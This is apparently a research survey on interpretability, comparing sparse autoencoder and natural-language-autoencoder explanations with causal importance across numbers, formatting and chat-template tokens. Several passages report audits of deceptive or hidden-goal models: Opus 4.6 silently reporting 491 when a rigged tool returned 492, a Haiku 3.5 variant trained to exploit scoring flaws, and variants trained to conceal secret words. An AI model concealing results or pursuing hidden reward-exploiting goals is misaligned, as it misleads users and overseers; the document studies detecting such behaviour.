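An SAE feature's label describes when the feature fires, but not what effect changing the feature has. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured the gap between the two. They scored how strongly a feature's activity is associated with the model's answer, rather than how well the feature is explained. Researchers often use this kind of score to search for the features behind a behaviour.

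They used four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. For each selected feature, they predicted the effect of an intervention in two ways, with a linear probe fitted to the feature's normal activity and with the gradient. The effect predicted by the gradient was typically 3 to 5% as large as the one predicted by the probe. When they ablated single features, the gradient got the direction of the change right in 91 to 97% of the cases where anything changed, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below chance because it read only the last token, where many of the features never fire. It predicted no change for those features, which counted as wrong.

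Observing a feature isn't enough to determine its effect on the output, as a small example from the paper shows. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal in normal use, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Running the model on more text won't reveal this, because the two entries never differ. Guo and colleagues prove a general version: if normal activations never vary along some direction, observing them can't rule out any effect of a change in that direction.

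In one of their real cases, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. Ablating the feature their discovery method ranked first barely changes this, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raises it to 40%. They picked this case afterwards as an illustration. Gradients have limits too. Guo and colleagues found that gradients became unreliable for most features when they pushed a feature to five times its highest normal value.

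The study shows that any difficulty score based on activity alone, which includes most automated interpretability scores, can be unrelated to effect even when the measurement is sound. It doesn't show that hard-to-explain features are important, since the problem affects well-labelled and badly labelled features alike.

### A toy model with known features

In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) avoided this problem by training a tiny model to compress 32 known features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. The training weighted some features more than others, and the model kept the 22 with the most weight and dropped the other 10.

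Bal then trained SAEs on the 8-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 surviving features to the SAE feature pointing in the most similar direction. To test each match, Bal showed the model one true feature on its own, ablated the matched SAE feature, and divided the drop in the true feature's output by the average change in all the other outputs. Bal calls this ratio specificity. It is high when the SAE feature controls its target and little else.

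Across a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one, the closeness of the geometric match correlated with the logarithm of specificity at 0.657. The median specificity was 169 in the good SAE and zero in the degraded one, because 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 matched features never fired when their target was shown alone. According to the detailed results, only one of these 17 had met the usual standard for a successful match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes all of them as having met it. The other 16 were poor matches, so their failure to fire is much less surprising.

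A rerun with stricter control over randomness gave a milder result. In the degraded SAE, 18 features now met the standard, and three of those never fired. The correlation, this time calculated only for features that fired, was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the degraded one. In this experiment at least, geometry predicted effect less well in the degraded SAE, which most needed checking.

Even the good SAE had two features that matched almost perfectly and never fired, and Bal traced both to the same cause. The toy model had stored two true features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that line. An SAE feature can only take positive values, so it fired for one of the two true features and never for the other. Ablating it had no effect on the other, but forcing it on with a negative sign had a strong and specific effect. A researcher who tried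 only ablation would have concluded that this direction was useless.

Bal also ran the audit with 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven concepts passed a lowered matching standard of 0.5, and one of those never fired, so there is too little data to estimate a rate.

Specificity describes the SAE's features, so the correlation of 0.657 doesn't show that the model's hard-to-explain features are unimportant. All 22 true features continued to work in the toy model, however badly the SAE matched them. An SAE feature that matches poorly and has no effect is a faulty explanation of something that may still be important. The ten dropped features fit the claim better, because the model was short of space and discarded what contributed least to its training score. But a dropped feature is no longer in the activations, so an auditor won't come across it as something hard to explain.

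### The part that SAEs leave out

Engels and colleagues came closest to testing the claim directly when they compared the linearly predictable and nonlinear parts of SAE error. The nonlinear part is harder to explain. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linearly predictable part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability.

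If harder meant less important, restoring the nonlinear part of the SAE's error, which is the harder part to explain, should help the model less than its size would suggest. Researchers tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, then measuring how much of the lost predictive performance came back. Each part restored roughly the share that its size predicted, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more. Losing the nonlinear part therefore did about as much damage, relative to its size, as losing the linear part.

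This result counts against the claim as a general rule, though the two parts differed only modestly in difficulty. It is also an average over ordinary text at one layer, and Engels and colleagues did not break down the damage by type of token. The nonlinear error could, for example, do all its damage at names and none at commas.

They did check whether the identity of the token predicts the size of the error. In the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, token identity predicted it better than the activation itself did, but in later layers it was a much worse predictor. So past the earliest layers, difficulty seems to depend heavily on how the model processes a token in its context, which a category such as "punctuation" can only partly capture.

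Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Gurnee that SAE errors raise a model's loss more than random changes of the same size do. Follow-up work found that this difference disappears when SAE errors are instead compared with changes that point along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as swapping in some of the content of another text, and considerably more than random noise.

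Later work suggests that some of the remainder is hard only for a particular SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The general SAEs had apparently missed structure that SAEs can readily learn. An auditor who judged importance by how badly a general SAE explains clinical terms would be measuring the effect of that SAE's training data.

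SAEs can reconstruct activations less accurately yet preserve a model's predictions better. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable component from the activations before training SAEs on the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than standard ones, but the model's predictions suffered less when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier example by Braun and colleagues, who compared a standard SAE with one trained mainly to preserve the model's output. The standard SAE had 593 features clustered around one direction in which activations varied a lot, while the other had two. Replacing the value along that direction with values from other text, at every token except the first, barely changed the output.

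The survey also covers a representation that matters despite being a poor fit for an SAE. Some models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while an SAE treats each feature as a single direction. Patching the circle changed the model's answers on two tasks about dates. Researchers still disagree about whether the circle is one feature or several overlapping ones.

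### A few parts do most of the work

Most parts of a model have little effect on any given output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". The model has more than 450,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers, and all of them are active to some degree at every token. They ranked the neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

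They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons that passed their threshold for influence, they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in five cases out of six. The readable account covers 9% of the neurons that passed the threshold. They didn't test whether the other 234 were hard to explain, but accounts like this make influential parts look easier to explain than they are, because people choose the clearest parts to show.

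An auditor might well skip the description of one of the 23 neurons, the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. Yet adjusting that neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But single neurons may be less decisive in larger models. The same survey reports that ablating a neuron for French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, while ablating a comparable neuron in a model with 6.9 billion raised it by only 0.2%.

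The connections inside a model follow a similar pattern. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic trained a one-layer model and rewrote it as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated each connection's effect on the output, using the same approximation to the KL divergence as in the previous section. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38. From a random sample, they estimated that 2.43% of connections provide 90% of the total benefit to the model's predictions.

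A connection's size was a poor guide to its effect. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection is a side effect of packing many connections into few dimensions. Other parts of the model outweigh it, so its measured effect is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from the same token. Reconstruction error is also based on size, so it has the same weakness. But nearly half of the sampled connections helped at least slightly on average, so the large part of this model that looks inactive isn't simply waste. Turner and colleagues studied a model with only 2.9 million parameters, and the percentages may be very different in a large one.

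This concentration makes the claim about hard representations easy to misread. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 activations, of which 1% have a large effect and 20% are hard to explain. If difficulty and importance are completely unrelated, 200 of the 1,000 important activations will be among the hard ones. It will then be true that 99% of hard activations are unimportant. But 99% of the easy ones are unimportant too, and an auditor who skips the hard ones will miss a fifth of everything that matters. The useful quantity is the ratio

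$$R = \frac{P(\text{important} \mid \text{hard})}{P(\text{important})}$$

which is 1 when the two are unrelated, as in this example. The claim needs $R$ to be well below 1. Finding that most hard activations do nothing when ablated says very little about $R$ unless someone ablates easy ones as well.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure explanation difficulty and causal importance on the same activations and report the results by type of token. The tools for such a study exist. Gemma 3 12B would be a reasonable model to start with, because it has both a public NLA and public SAEs, and the experiment could go as follows:

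1. Collect ordinary documents and chats, along with texts in which a later question depends on an earlier number, formatting choice or rare word.
2. Sort the tokens into numbers, formatting, rare tokens and ordinary words by rules fixed in advance, and sample activations from each group at several layers.
3. Explain every sampled activation with both tools and record how difficult it was.
4. Patch in an activation from a matching text, such as one with "Flight 517" in place of "Flight 382", and add up the KL divergence over the following tokens, including the answer to the question.
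5. Separately, patch in the version rebuilt from the explanation and measure the divergence in the same way.

Step 4 measures the importance of the information that differs between the two texts. Step 5 measures the damage done by the explanation's errors, and would show whether the unexplained part is less harmful at some tokens than at others. For a group of tokens $T$, the rate of harm is

$$r_T = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} \mathrm{KL}_i}{\sum_{i \in T} \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2}$$

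Dividing by the squared error makes the groups comparable, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error when the error is small. If formatting tokens accounted for 40% of the total error but only 10% of the total damage, they would cause one sixth as much damage per unit of error as all other tokens, and the claim would hold for formatting on average. For the NLA, the researchers would also have to restore each activation's original length before patching in the rebuilt version.

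Reporting results separately for the ordinary texts and the question-answering texts from step 1 would show whether a token type is unimportant in general or only when the text doesn't require the model to use it.

Reconstruction error shouldn't be the only measure of difficulty in step 3. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs, the explanations became better at distinguishing a text from a close relative with a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", but unsupported claims also increased. An activation can therefore count as easy by one measure and hard by another. Testing whether a reader can use the explanation to tell apart two texts that differ only in a digit, a line break or a rare name would show whether the explanation conveys that detail, and a linear probe would show whether the activation contains it.

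A few unusual tokens could distort the averages. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* found that the extremely long activations in Qwen3-8B occur at the first token of every text and sometimes at one other token. In one of the paper's two text collections, that other token was usually a digit. Including these tokens would make digits look far harder than they normally are, so the results need to list them separately. Position is another source of bias, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each text for this reason. Comparing tokens at similar positions would also remove this bias, while keeping the start of a conversation.

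Noise can also hide a real relationship. If repeated measurements of difficulty correlate with each other at $\rho_d$, and repeated measurements of importance at $\rho_c$, a true correlation $r$ will appear as about

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r\sqrt{\rho_d\,\rho_c}$$

If the measurements of difficulty and importance each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. Each measurement therefore needs repeating on at least part of the sample, with new explanations and different replacement texts.

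The sample has to be large because important activations are rare. If 1% of activations are important and difficulty is unrelated to importance, 1,000 hard activations will include about ten important ones, and chance could shift an estimate of $R$ by about 60% either way. With 20,000 hard activations, the margin falls to about 14%. A total sample of 100,000 activations would require roughly 13 million tokens of NLA text at the usual output length of the released open-model verbalizers. Patching each activation twice would add 200,000 model runs. Researchers could reduce that number by using gradients to choose which activations to patch, as long as they also patched a random sample of the rest.

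## Numbers

Arithmetic is a cleaner test of a verbalizer than most subjects because a number in an explanation is either right or wrong. The results so far are poor, which supports the claim that numbers are hard to explain. They are much weaker evidence that numbers are unimportant, because a number's importance depends on what the model has to do with it.

### Good descriptions with the wrong numbers

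Activation oracles answer questions, so one can ask them for the result of a calculation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests this with public oracles for the Qwen3 models, using activations from before the model began its answer. The oracle produced the same handful of numbers for every problem, always including 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

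The oracle failed even with activations from the whole question, which could have let it succeed without finding the model's answer. It could have recovered the wording of the problem from the activations or, as a capable language model, done the calculation itself. The paper recommends that future tests control for both shortcuts, for instance by asking the same questions without activations. However, the right number may have ranked just behind a few habitual guesses, which the experimenters didn't check.

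Training on reconstruction instead of questions gives much the same result. Chalnev, who according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues independently developed a method close to theirs, trained a verbalizer to turn activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B into text from which they could be reconstructed. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But for calculations such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions mostly gave 5, 10, 12 or 15, regardless of the answer. A word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob was described as Sarah giving away marbles.

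Chalnev then trained a linear probe on activations from the same position and layer. On problems of medium difficulty, the probe predicted the first digit of the answer with 100% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information about the answer that the verbalizer left out. This rules out absent information, one of the three causes of failure described earlier, but only for the first digit. An answer that starts with 2 could be 28 or 2,150. The probe's success also doesn't show that later layers use the digit.

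Other general-purpose tools also miss numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the earlier tokens of a long number can be recovered from the activation at its last token. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, a probe designed for numbers recovered the token just before the last one with 99% accuracy, although accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. The tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, was only about 50% accurate and recovered no tokens more than two positions back. A researcher using only the tuned lens would have concluded that the model does not retain most of a long number.

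### Unspoken reasoning in competition mathematics

Simple arithmetic involves little reasoning that an explanation could reveal. In June 2026, Hu and Greenblatt published a harder test, which Bazzani and Mossing later adapted. It measures whether NLA explanations show how a model reached its answer to a maths problem when it had to answer immediately. Hu and Greenblatt used about 900 fairly easy competition problems from American middle schools and Hungarian high schools. They used the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to explain the last activation before the answer. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation on whether it revealed the method, the intermediate values and the final answer, and whether the steps led to that answer.

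Some explanations look like reasoning. When asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma correctly answered 2, and the explanation contained the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer. In a problem about water for 12 scouts and 3 leaders, the explanation contained the intermediate total, 15. But most explanations mixed relevant methods and numbers with irrelevant ones. The model's answer often appeared in the text but rarely stood out from the other candidates. More training may not help, since Bazzani and Mossing's scores on their version fell late in training.

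Even a coherent explanation might not reflect the model's own reasoning, because a verbalizer that can guess the problem and the answer from the activation can invent steps that connect them. Hu and Greenblatt looked for evidence against this and found little. Explanations that a model made up from only the problem and the answer could reconstruct the activation about as well as real ones.

The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did worse still. On these problems, its reconstructions were on average further from the activations than a single fixed vector was. Much of that error came from a constant bias, and with the bias removed, more than three quarters of the reconstructions were closer than the fixed vector. So the reconstructions contained some information that distinguished one problem from another. But when Hu and Greenblatt changed only the key number in a problem, the reconstructions hardly reflected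 the change.

Hu and Greenblatt also tested explanations of wrong answers, since a good explanation might reveal the mistake. One problem asked for the smallest positive $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which pass a common test for primes without being prime, and 561 is the smallest of them. Hu and Greenblatt corrected this idea in the explanation and used the edit to change the activation, as in the rhyming experiment with the rabbit and the mouse. Gemma then answered correctly.

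This is weaker evidence that the explanation had found the cause than it looks, because Opus 4.7 could easily guess the same mistake from just the problem and the wrong answer. Hu and Greenblatt also tried such corrections on 65 promising cases. Edits based on a problem's own explanation fixed 11 of them, and edits borrowed from a random other problem fixed 10. Often, disturbing the activation in almost any way was enough. Among Gemma's 763 wrong answers, the graders found only two where the explanation pointed fairly clearly to a mistake.

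Not all of this is due to the NLA. Hu and Greenblatt trained linear probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80% of the time, but at the NLA's layer, two thirds of the way through the model, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The result is tentative because they had little data, but it suggests that on many of these problems Gemma hadn't yet computed an answer at that layer, so there was none for the NLA to reveal.

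### How models store numbers

The mistakes that models make in arithmetic suggest that they store numbers as digits rather than as quantities. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. For example, the model is more likely to turn 833 into 633 or 823 than into 831 or 834, which would be the likely errors if it stored 833 as a quantity.

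They proposed that the model stores each digit separately, as a point on a circle:

$$d \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

Each digit is a point on a circle, 36 degrees from the next digit, with 9 next to 0. The number 382 corresponds to three points, at 108, 288 and 72 degrees on separate circles. Probes built this way recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A similar probe that placed whole numbers around one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

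Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses these circles. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should add 5 to it, or subtract 5 if it is 5 or more. They gave the model prompts like "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit of the number at layer 3, before the information could spread to the position where the model answers. Flipping the 7, for example, should change the answer to 325. Depending on which digit they flipped, the model gave the exact predicted answer 10 to 15% of the time and a close one about half the time. Substituting a random number would give the predicted answer 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the many misses suggest that the model also stores the number in other ways.

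Circular patterns are easy to over-interpret. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model examined. The same patterns appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers. An older type of network, the LSTM, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same data. But a linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's number vectors and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. The average vectors for the ten last digits were well separated in both networks, but the LSTM's vectors for individual numbers varied so much around those averages that the groups overlapped.

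Newer models may also rely less on circles. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) learned a set of 22 directions in Gemma 4 12B that could swap one arithmetic answer for another. The half that best fitted a circular code produced only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why a verbalizer gets digits wrong

English has an exact name for every whole number, so a lack of words can't be the main obstacle. The way NLA training scores explanations is a more likely one. Suppose a digit sits on a circle of radius $r$, in an activation of length one, and all ten digits are equally common. If the explanation leaves the digit out, the reconstructor's best guess is the centre of the circle, which adds $r^2$ to the squared error. If the explanation gives a random digit and the reconstructor uses it, the average cost is

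$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} 2r^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi k}{10}\right) = 2r^2$$

Using an unreliable digit therefore incurs twice the loss of ignoring it. A reconstructor that receives mostly wrong digits will learn to ignore them, and the verbalizer is then neither rewarded for correct digits nor penalized for invented ones. This may explain why explanations are full of confident wrong numbers.

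The possible gain is also small. If the radius $r$ is 0.1, a correct digit that the reconstructor uses lowers the squared error by 0.01, while the total error might be 0.2 or 0.3. Describing the topic and the kind of text can lower the error much more. This radius is only an example, and nobody seems to have measured how much of an NLA's error comes from digits. But the argument fits the descriptions that verbalizers produce, which get the kind of problem right and the quantities wrong.

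A verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model, and models can be bad at stating what they encode about numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that when seven open models compared numbers written in different notations, they were right 57% of the time on average, little better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 92%, and adding a term that rewarded accurate probing of the activations raised it to 95%. Training aimed at numbers might also help verbalizers.

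### The calculation that beat the tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test from one of Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The system prompt included a statement that the user couldn't see the tool's output and an instruction to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

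The transcript alone doesn't show whether the model misread the tool's output, redid the calculation afterwards or had its own answer all along. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch at that point, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

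They checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the model called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both numbers contributed to the model's answer, but the one it had computed itself contributed more.

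The numbers were consequential here because the competition between them determined what the user was told. Yet the difference between them barely changes a reconstruction score. If Opus 4.6 stored digits on circles with the radius of 0.1 used above, confusing 491 with 492 would add about 0.004 to the squared error.

The case also shows that an NLA can get a specific number right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs over several tokens. In their tests, recurring claims were more often true. An auditor looking at only one token would have had little reason to trust "491" over any other number in the explanation.

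An attribution graph is only an estimate, and Šekrst and Geld argue that it remains a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and the output changes as predicted. In this case, researchers could run the model on a similar problem whose answer is 503, then copy the activations that encode its early answer into the original run, leaving the tool's 492 in place. If the model then reports 503, its own calculation determines the answer. If it reports 492, the tool's result determines the answer once the early answer no longer supports 491.

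### Telling a decisive number from an incidental one

Most numbers in a text have little influence on a model's answer. Suppose a model reads a medical leaflet that includes "See page 214. The usual dose is 40 mg," and someone asks how much to take. A verbalizer may be equally bad at describing both numbers, but only the dose determines the answer.

Patching can show whether the page number or the dose affects the model's answer. Researchers would take the replacement activations from two altered copies of the leaflet, one with the page number changed to 371 and one with the dose changed to 60 mg. Patching in the new page number should change almost nothing, while patching in the new dose should change the answer to 60 mg. If the model were asked which page to consult, the results would be reversed. Because a number's importance depends on the question, it can't be determined from a list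 of token types.

The researchers should patch every token of the number at an early layer, before the model copies it to later tokens. They should then measure the effect where the model gives its answer, as with the flight number.

Juan and colleagues show why the measurement has to cover the whole answer. Gemma 4 12B writes numbers one digit at a time. They split their 22 directions into 9 that affect the digit the model is about to write and 13 that the output layer can't read directly. For an answer such as 52, they left the first group alone and replaced the contents of the second with those from a problem whose answer was 57. The probability of writing 5 first was 96% with or without the replacement. But once the model had written the 5, its most likely next digit was the second digit of the other problem's answer in 77.6% of cases. Measuring only the next token would have made those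 13 directions seem unimportant. Ministral 3 14B behaved the same way.

Sometimes only one property of a number matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, though 68 would have broken the instruction just as much. They then used the same editing method at the end of that line of code, changing the NLA's explanation so that it described even numbers as penalised. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and random changes of the same kind had less effect. Whether the model followed the instruction depended on its information about the reward, which the NLA could put into words.

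### Worse reconstruction when the answer is wrong

One small experiment suggests that hard-to-explain activations are concentrated where the model makes mistakes, which we wouldn't expect if they were unimportant. The experiment used the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to compare activations that led to right and wrong answers on school-level word problems. Reconstruction error was about 30% higher when the answer was wrong. Some explanations also broke down into repetition, garbled text or blocks of emoji, but only for wrong answers.

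Štefánik and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 3.2 3B. Their number probes recovered the correct result of a calculation more accurately when the model went on to answer correctly. Moving the activations towards the pattern for the right result corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. These are the best results across layers and settings, and the method requires knowing the right answer in advance, but they show that the precision of the stored number can affect the output.

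The link to NLA reconstruction is weaker evidence. Difficult problems may produce both unusual activations and wrong answers, without either causing the other. The experiment also covered only one small model and one NLA, and Hu and Greenblatt found that this NLA did badly on maths in general. Even if the 30% gap is typical, it is a difference between averages, so the reconstruction errors for right and wrong answers could still overlap too much to identify a particular mistake. A better test would sample several answers to each problem, keep the problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and compare the reconstruction error at the same point in the right and wrong answers.

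## Formatting, punctuation and chat-template tokens

In the test of the Gemma 3 12B NLA described earlier, whitespace and punctuation were among the hardest chat tokens to reconstruct. The reason numbers are hard to explain, that explanations get the details wrong, doesn't apply to spaces and commas, which have no such details. The experimenter didn't measure causal importance, so we don't know whether the model uses whatever the NLA fails to convey at these tokens.

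### Why a space is hard to reconstruct

A little arithmetic shows how the experimenter's guess, that a word reveals more of its activation than a space does, could produce this pattern. Suppose an explanation names the current token $t$ and nothing else. The reconstructor's best guess is then $\mu_t$, the average activation for that token, and for activations of length one the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mu_t \rVert^2 \mid t\right] = 1 - \lVert \mu_t \rVert^2$$

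If a token always appears in similar contexts, its activations point in similar directions, and their average is long. To use invented lengths, an average of length 0.9 gives an error of 0.19. If the activations at spaces point in many directions and their average has length 0.6, the error is 0.64. Naming the token could therefore explain most of the activation at a word but much less of the activation at a space.

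Another result from the same experiment fits this account. Gemma's explanations usually describe the kind of document, quote some nearby text, and then describe the last token. Deleting the first two parts raised the reconstruction error only slightly, while deleting the description of the last token raised it much more.

So a high error at a space doesn't have to mean that the NLA does a worse job there. It may simply have more context to convey. A fairer score would compare the error with the spread around the token's own average:

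$$\text{FVE}_t = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 \mid t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mu_t \rVert^2 \mid t\right]}$$

If the NLA's error were 0.10 at the word and 0.30 at the space, the scores would be 0.47 and 0.53. The error would be three times as large at the space, but the NLA would have conveyed a slightly larger share of the information that isn't in the token itself. The experiment compared only raw errors.

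Whether the model uses the context held at a space is a matter for interventions.

### A plan at a line break, a reward at a bracket

In a rhyming couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained and edited the activation at the line break after "grab it,", before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line. The explanation described a humorous verse about a rabbit, but it also quoted lines that aren't in the poem and placed "rabbit" just before the line break. A check against the text would have marked that placement as false, although "rabbit" was the rhyme the model was about to use.

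Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" gave them two rebuilt vectors, and they pushed the activation along the difference $\Delta$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the length of the push relative to the activation. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked cleanly only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

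Adding a vector half as long as the activation changes it a lot, and the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the effect may partly have come from making that word more likely in general. The result from Claude Haiku 3.5 is more convincing because replacing the whole activation worked consistently. If the plan had also been present at other tokens, strongly enough to decide the rhyme, the model should still have written "rabbit" after the replacement.

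The experiment with the rewarded even numbers avoids the problem of promoting a word. The activation that mattered was at the closing angle bracket of the tag around the reward code. The edit changed only "reward" to "penalty", and steering at that token alone made odd numbers more common, while Opus 4.6 still always answered with a number. But the behaviour is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the effect did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

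These tokens may hold so much information because of their position. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the line break is the first token at which the model has processed the whole line, and the closing bracket is the first at which it has processed the whole tag. Both would therefore be convenient places to store a summary. They would also be hard to explain, because the summary can't be inferred from the token itself.

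### The markers around a chat

A chat model receives each conversation in a template, which uses fixed tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so if a token's activations differ between two conversations, the difference must come from the preceding text or the token's position.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to the marker for the assistant's turn in the version of Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motivation to exploit flaws in its scoring system. They used nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. As NLA training went on, the explanations mentioned the scoring flaws more often, though with an unexplained spike halfway through. Some named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws.

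The researchers chose this marker because earlier work often found related features there, so the nine prompts don't show that it was better than other tokens. The auditing runs are better evidence. In typical successful runs, the AI auditor applied the NLA across a whole response, and mentions of the scoring flaws still appeared most often at the assistant marker. Most of what the NLA revealed about the model's motivation therefore came from a formatting token.

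Research on refusals relies on the same part of the template. *COSMIC* (2025) describes a method for finding the directions in activation space that make a model refuse. The method averages the activations at the last five template tokens after the user's instruction, separately for harmful and harmless requests, and subtracts one average from the other. At these tokens the model is preparing to answer, and the activations contain less information about the topic of the request than those at the words of the request.

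*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found that SAE features for refusal tended to be most active on the final template tokens. When the researchers deleted those tokens, the two models they tested refused much less often. The paper attributes the drop to the unfamiliar input, since a chat model normally never sees a conversation without these tokens, so the result is weaker evidence of their importance than it appears. The deletion also weakened the refusal features, and the paper suggests that earlier harmful words set up a signal that becomes active at the template tokens. A cleaner test would keep the tokens and replace their activations with those from a harmless request.

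### Before the user has asked anything

Some of the most revealing tokens come before the user's message. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used four open models and 20 variants of each, every one trained to conceal a different secret word. They gave each variant and its original the same neutral prompts and subtracted the activations at each token $p$:

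$$\Delta_p = h_p^{\text{variant}} - h_p^{\text{original}}$$

They then had the original model's NLA describe the difference four times and checked whether any description contained the secret word. The word appeared most often in descriptions of the template tokens around the system prompt for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B, and of the template tokens that introduce the user's turn for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 12B did worst overall, and its best position was the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant."

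The high averages at these early tokens mostly reflect how many of the 20 variants' words are readable at each position. The user's message can't affect activations that come before it, so $\Delta_p$ is the same vector for every prompt, and the NLA tends to find a given variant's word either almost always or almost never. Within the user's message, success rates were lower, mostly under 30%, but fewer variants scored zero. The NLA also tended to mention "book", and less often "song", for variants with other secrets.

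The assistant's turn was the least informative part of the prompt, which seems to conflict with the result from Haiku 3.5, but the two tests measured different things. The first subtracted the original model's activations to isolate what training changed, and its neutral prompt was unlikely to make the variant use its secret just before answering. The Haiku test produced explanations of single activations from one model, some of which came from prompts designed to bring out the model's odd habits.

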